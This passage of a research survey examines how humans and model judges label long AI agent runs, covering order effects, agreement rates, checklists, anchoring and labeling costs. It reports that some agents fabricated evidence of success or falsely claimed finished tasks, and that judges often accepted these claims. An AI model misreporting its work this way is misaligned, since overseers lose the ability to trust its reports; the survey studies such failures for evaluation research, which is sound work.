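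Developers could also replace the outcome's place in the weighted sum with a separate term for the final state, perhaps based on an automatic check that the requested file exists and opens. They would keep this term when they drop the position weights. The weights would then reflect less of the legitimate emphasis on the outcome. Scoring the outcome separately is easy when success only requires that a file exist, but much harder when someone has to judge the quality of a report.

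### What the correction costs

Position weights add no labeler time per label, but they can greatly increase the number of labels a project needs. Other things being equal, the information a choice provides about a step's reward is proportional to the square of the step's weight. With a γ of 0.9, a step 22 places before the last has a weight of about 0.1, so learning its reward equally well takes about 100 times as many labels as learning the last step's. A step 44 places before the last takes about 10,000 times as many. Correct weights can keep a model from learning the wrong rewards for these early steps, but they cannot replace judgments that labelers did not make.

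Estimating more weights also takes more data. A single γ can be fit with little data, but it only allows influence to change steadily towards one end of the episode. Separate weights for each tenth of an episode could describe labelers who remember both the beginning and the end, but they require estimating nine free numbers instead of one. A weight for every step of a 300-step episode would be hard to estimate without many thousands of labels.

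Researchers disagree about which end of a trajectory to favor. B-Pref uses a factor of 0.9 to give early steps less weight, while the off-road driving study by Nayak and colleagues uses the same factor to give late steps less weight. Labelers may also differ in which end they favor, in which case one shared set of weights could come out nearly equal across timesteps and correct nobody's bias. Separate weights for each labeler would avoid this, but only if each person labels enough episodes for their weights to be estimated.

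A weighted model can predict new labels better than an equal-weight one and still have the wrong rewards, because its weights may capture effects that are actually due to differences in reward. To confirm that the correction worked, a project needs to check the rewards against an independent standard, such as a sample of episodes that experts have examined step by step.

Simulation offers such a standard, because the researchers know the true reward. They could have the Myopic program label whole episodes that always end in the same way, fit γ and the rewards together, train an agent on the rewards without the weights, and measure how well it does. None of the studies described here ran this test. Lee and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues gave Myopic labels to algorithms that weight all timesteps equally. Kim and colleagues fitted weights, but their simulated labels had no position bias.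 Fitting weights to Myopic labels would take only computing time, and it would show whether the correction works under ideal conditions before anyone relies on it for human labels.

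## How agent-labeling projects collect and check labels, and what it costs

Several recent projects have collected detailed human labels of long agent episodes, usually to test automatic judges or to find out why agents fail. Their protocols include checklists, step labels and repeated readings. The teams use these to get accurate labels and do not present them as remedies for order effects.

### What labelers have to answer

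For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents and had six experts answer the same three questions about each run: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it looped through actions that made no progress. The last two questions on this short checklist make labelers look at the middle of a run. The answers are not combined into one score, so a good ending cannot offset a side effect. But labelers still judge success once for the whole run, and that judgment carries all the risks of a final rating.

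Hu and colleagues use a longer checklist for computer-use agents. Ten graduate students marked every item in a task's rubric as passed or failed and had to cite the steps that supported each label. For failed runs, they also marked the step that caused the failure and the step where it first became visible. The labelers worked from the same rules as the project's model judge. To guard against persuasive endings, one rule is that a claim made only in the agent's final message does not count unless an action, output or screenshot supports it.

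The protocol of Sun and colleagues instead relies on thorough reading. Their website replays each run step by step, and labelers must write down their reasons for each verdict, partly to discourage snap judgments. Writing down reasons resembles the self-review that removed the recency effect among auditors, although the team did not test whether it did so here. Labelers also had to fail any run in which the agent gave an answer it had not obtained or verified through the computer, even if the answer was correct, so they could not judge a run by its ending alone.

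Some projects ask reviewers for a timeline. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. For each run, reviewers marked the decisive error (median around step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (around step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (around step 16). In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually once it could no longer recover. A labeler who gave too much weight to the ending would be especially likely to misjudge those runs.

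The most detailed labels cover every step. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a run into a nested list of steps and has the labeler answer questions about each one. The user writes the questions and can make one depend on the answer to another, so that, for example, the labeler is asked what went wrong only after calling an error critical. In one run, a team of agents answered a trivia question correctly, so a verdict on the whole run would record only a success. The step labels also show eight wasted search cycles.

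Step labels are like ratings of very short segments, but Huang and colleagues do not combine them into an overall score. Their screen keeps the agent's final answer visible while the labeler scrolls through the steps. This makes it easier to see what each step contributed, but the labeler judges even the first step knowing how the run ended.

### Where labelers disagree

People agree fairly well on whether an agent succeeded. Two experts gave the same verdict on 89.3% of the runs that Lù and colleagues had labeled twice. In Sun and colleagues' project, three of the six labelers judged each run, and pairs agreed 83.3% of the time. Hu and colleagues report 89.2% to 98.6% agreement, depending on the agent. The 98.6% overstates how well people can judge success, because that agent failed nearly every task and two people who answered "failed" that often would have agreed on most runs by chance.

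Agreement is much lower when people have to find the step that caused a failure. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 recorded steps. Labelers looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired. This step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of the runs more than 100 steps followed it.

In one run of 223 steps, several agents planned a trip for a user with a budget of $1,200. Around step 73, one agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. Other agents checked the budget repeatedly and even corrected a separate arithmetic mistake, but they kept the wrong hotel price. The final itinerary listed the hotel without a price. With the right price, flights and hotel alone cost $1,230. To find the cause, a labeler had to connect the final itinerary with a note from about 150 steps earlier. The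 late arithmetic correction could easily have led the labeler to think the budget was now sound.

The project collected at least two labels for 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of labels. The table separates pairs in which the same agent role was blamed, such as the planner or the hotel agent, from pairs in which different roles were blamed.

| Pairs of labels | Same step | More than 20 steps apart | Median gap |
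|---|---|---|---|
| All 310 pairs | 40.3% | 38.1% | 5 steps |
| Same role blamed (205) | 59.0% | 24.4% | 0 steps |
| Different roles blamed (105) | 3.8% | 64.8% | 42 steps |

Only 31 of the 185 pairs that disagreed on the step were within five steps of each other. Many of the large gaps seem to come from different views of who was responsible. If a planner gives a poor instruction and another agent carries it out badly, two people who remember the whole run equally well can still blame different steps.

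Practice may improve agreement. In a training round on 100 other runs, only 24.7% of pairs chose the same step, and 46.6% were more than 20 steps apart. The team then refined how labelers searched the logs and recorded evidence, without changing the definition of a root cause. The two sets of runs could also differ in difficulty, so the improvement may not be due to training.

### Shorter and longer episodes

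In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three people independently labeled the critical error in each failed run of customer-service tasks and much longer programming tasks. The paper reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Tasks | Runs | Average length | Pairs choosing the same step | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 400 | 29 steps | 91.2% | 0.91 |
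| Programming | 86 | 120 steps | 66.7% | 0.67 |

The true difference is larger than the one in the table. The team first labeled 110 programming runs, then dropped 24 in which no two people had chosen the same step. Counting those runs lowers agreement on programming tasks from 66.7% to about 52%.

The type of task, as well as length, could explain the lower agreement. Code is harder to follow than a conversation about a flight booking, and many programming errors are poor design choices with no single obvious moment of failure. Comparing short and long runs of the same kind of task would better test the effect of length.

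Step labels are hard to turn into a verdict on success because averaging them would unfairly penalize the agent for errors it later repaired. In another part of the project, three people inspected every step of 50 failed runs and unanimously marked 381 steps as errors. Of the 331 that were not a run's critical error, the agent later repaired 62%.

Labels of what later happened to an error were less consistent (kappa 0.38) than labels of the error itself (kappa 0.54). Asking labelers to record repairs would reduce the unfairness of averaging, but it would also add noise.

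### Why disagreement does not reveal an order effect

An order effect can produce agreement between labelers as easily as disagreement, so these large gaps are not a reliable sign that some labelers favor the beginning of a run and others the end. Suppose an agent makes a decisive error at step 40 and an error message appears at step 90. If every labeler has a strong recency bias, they will all blame step 90 and agree perfectly on the wrong step.

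If half of the annotators blame step 40 and half blame step 90, about half of all pairs disagree by 50 steps. The agreement rate is the same whether recency misled the annotators who chose step 90 or they believed the agent still had a fair chance to recover until then.

As far as their published protocols show, none of these projects varied the order in which labelers saw the steps or measured primacy or recency effects. The closest thing to a sign of recency is in Sun and colleagues' data. The three labelers assigned to each run disagreed on 282 of the 1,128 runs, and most of the team's set of hard cases came from those. Many of the failures in that set end with the agent falsely claiming to have finished, so the endings may have swayed some labelers. But these runs also contain little visible evidence of failure elsewhere, which would divide labelers even without an order effect.

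The average position of the labels is also not enough to show a recency effect, because a late label suggests one only if the real error came earlier. Zhao and colleagues place the median decisive error at step 7, while Qi and colleagues find that critical errors often fall in the middle or later part of a run. The tasks can explain much of this difference, since Qi and colleagues' agents spent many steps gathering information before they made important decisions.

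A more useful measure is the signed error, the labeled step minus the true step. A positive average means that people choose steps that are too late. Measuring this requires finding the true step without relying on the same labelers. Software from Hu and colleagues provides much of what is needed. It records the correct value at every stage of a task and compares each run with those values to locate the root cause. Researchers could compare people's first, independent labels with that result.

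*LongRCA Bench* reports signed errors for its own model-based method but not for people. In a test on 41 runs whose root cause was an instruction from one agent to another, the method's usable answers placed the root cause an average of 24 steps too late.

To isolate the effect of reading order, a study would have to compare the positions of labels from forward and reversed readings. Even a positive signed error among people would not prove that order caused it, because symptoms come after causes and are often easier to see, so people might choose late steps whichever way they read.

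*LongRCA Bench* could have run this test without collecting more labels by having one person in each pair read the run in reverse. If the difference between two labels of the same run has a standard deviation of about 50 steps, as the reported gaps roughly suggest, the project's 294 pairs would have given it an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about eight steps.

Quality control can also hide an order effect. Majority votes and senior reviewers cannot correct a bias that everyone shares from reading the run from start to finish. Dropping the runs on which nobody agrees, as Qi and colleagues did, may remove the ambiguous cases in which order matters most.

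### What model judges can and cannot show

Testing different ways of reading a log is cheaper with models than with people. *LongRCA Bench* compared three ways for a model to do it: reading the whole log at once, scanning it step by step, or repeatedly splitting it in half and deciding which half contained the error (bisection). The table gives the share of runs in which the model found the exact root cause.

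| Model | Runs | Whole log | Step by step | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,140 | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 17.0% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 200 | 11.0% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 200 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Reading the whole log did better than reading step by step for four of the five models. Bisection ranked first for two models and last for two. With 200 runs, one percentage point is two runs, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The project's own method, which summarizes segments and retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, reached 24.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the full set.

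These results are weak evidence about how people should read logs. A model given the whole log can use all of it when it answers, whereas a person has to rely on memory or scroll back. None of the three methods reversed the log. They also differ in how much context the model has for each decision, so a difference in accuracy may not come from the order of the steps.

Sun and colleagues came slightly closer to testing position by changing which screenshots their judges saw. Showing the first screenshot and the last two, instead of the last five, changed average accuracy by less than half a point. But the judges still had the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions. Removing that text changed 22.7% of verdicts, which suggests that the judges relied mainly on the agent's own account. In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task as a success.

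### Summaries and drafts written by models

Several projects use models to help their human labelers. *LongRCA Bench* had a model summarize each part of a run so that labelers could find their way around. The team instructed the model not to judge the cause of the failure, and labelers had to support their answers with the original records. The summaries can make an early step easier to find again, which might weaken the recency effect, but they also influence which parts people read closely. If the model summarized part of the trip-planning run only as "recorded hotel prices", a labeler might never check whether those prices were per night.

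Drafts go further by proposing an answer. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft every label with supporting evidence. Two people then read the complete run, checked the evidence and decided on the final labels. They agreed very closely on the three dates, where weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was at least 0.94. But both reviewers worked from the same draft, so some of this agreement may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggested answer.

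Qi and colleagues gave their labelers proposals from three models and checked how often the final label matched each model's proposal. The rates ranged from 53% to 77% for the customer-service runs and from 31% to 56% for the programming runs. The team points out that no single model consistently determined the labels, but labelers could still have chosen the most plausible of the three proposals instead of searching the run themselves. High match rates are also hard to interpret, because a model's proposal may match the final label simply because it is correct.

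To measure anchoring, a project would give drafts to only a random half of its labelers. Huang and colleagues' tool would help because it records whether a person or a model produced each answer, but in its normal workflow the model answers first. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the draft would protect their independence but lose much of the time saved.

Sun and colleagues estimate that the most accurate of the 27 models they tested costs about $100 to judge all 1,019 of their runs, or about ten cents per run. But on the hard cases, that model was right only 69.7% of the time, no better than a judge that always answers "failed".

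### A budget for each protocol

Three projects report enough to estimate how long a person needs for one run. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from screen recordings of computer tasks, gives the clearest figure. Reviewers checked 850 recordings against instructions in 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each. The median recording in the benchmark has 121 steps. Judging an agent's run could take longer, because people performed the recorded tasks and the reviewers only had to confirm that each recording failed to meet an instruction written for a similar task.

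Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours labeling 1,128 runs of up to 100 steps, with three readings of each. This averages at most 14 minutes per reading, because the total also includes senior review and a second check of the hard cases. The team kept 1,019 runs, so each finished label took an average of about 47 minutes of work.

Finding a root cause takes longer. Labelers for *LongRCA Bench* typically needed 30 to 40 minutes per run, so their 1,343 labels in the main round took roughly 670 to 900 hours, not counting expert review.

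The budget below covers 1,000 episodes of about 120 steps and allows 15 minutes for one forward reading with a final rating. The other times are assumptions. A reversed reading takes 50% longer. Each segment rating takes 12 seconds, the time Smith's raters needed to give five ratings of a player. Each checklist question takes 30 seconds, including the time to cite a step. If different people rate the segments, each person needs an extra minute to read the task and a summary of the earlier segments.

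| Protocol | Minutes per episode | Hours per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One forward reading, final rating | 15 | 250 |
| One reading, forward for half of the episodes and reversed for the rest | 18.75 on average | 313 |
| Two readings by different people, one forward and one reversed | 37.5 | 625 |
| One reading with ten segment ratings and a final verdict | 17 | 283 |
| Ten segments rated by different people, no final verdict | 27 | 450 |
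| One reading with ten checklist questions | 20 | 333 |

Reading takes up most of the time, so questions that labelers answer during a single reading add relatively little to the budget. Segment ratings add 13% and a checklist adds 33%, while a second, reversed reading adds 150%. The estimate for segment ratings leaves out the fatigue that frequent questions can cause. It could also be too low if people reread parts of a segment before they rate it.

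Counterbalancing looks much better for a project that already collects two readings of each episode. Reading 1,000 episodes forward twice takes 500 hours, and reversing one of the two readings adds only 125 hours. A project limited to one reading per episode can reverse half of its episodes for 63 extra hours, which helps the reward model even though each label is still biased.

The ranking depends on how much longer people take to read in reverse. One forward and one reversed reading take 500 hours in total if both directions are equally fast, and 1,000 if the reversed reading takes three times as long. Nobody has published this ratio for agent episodes. Extra questions add proportionally less time as the reading gets longer. If one reading takes 35 minutes, as in the search for root causes, a five-minute checklist adds 14%.

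A project can also test for an order effect before it pays to correct one. Under the same assumptions, adding a reversed reading to each of 200 episodes takes 75 hours. If each episode was already going to be read twice, reversing one of the two readings adds only 25 hours in total.
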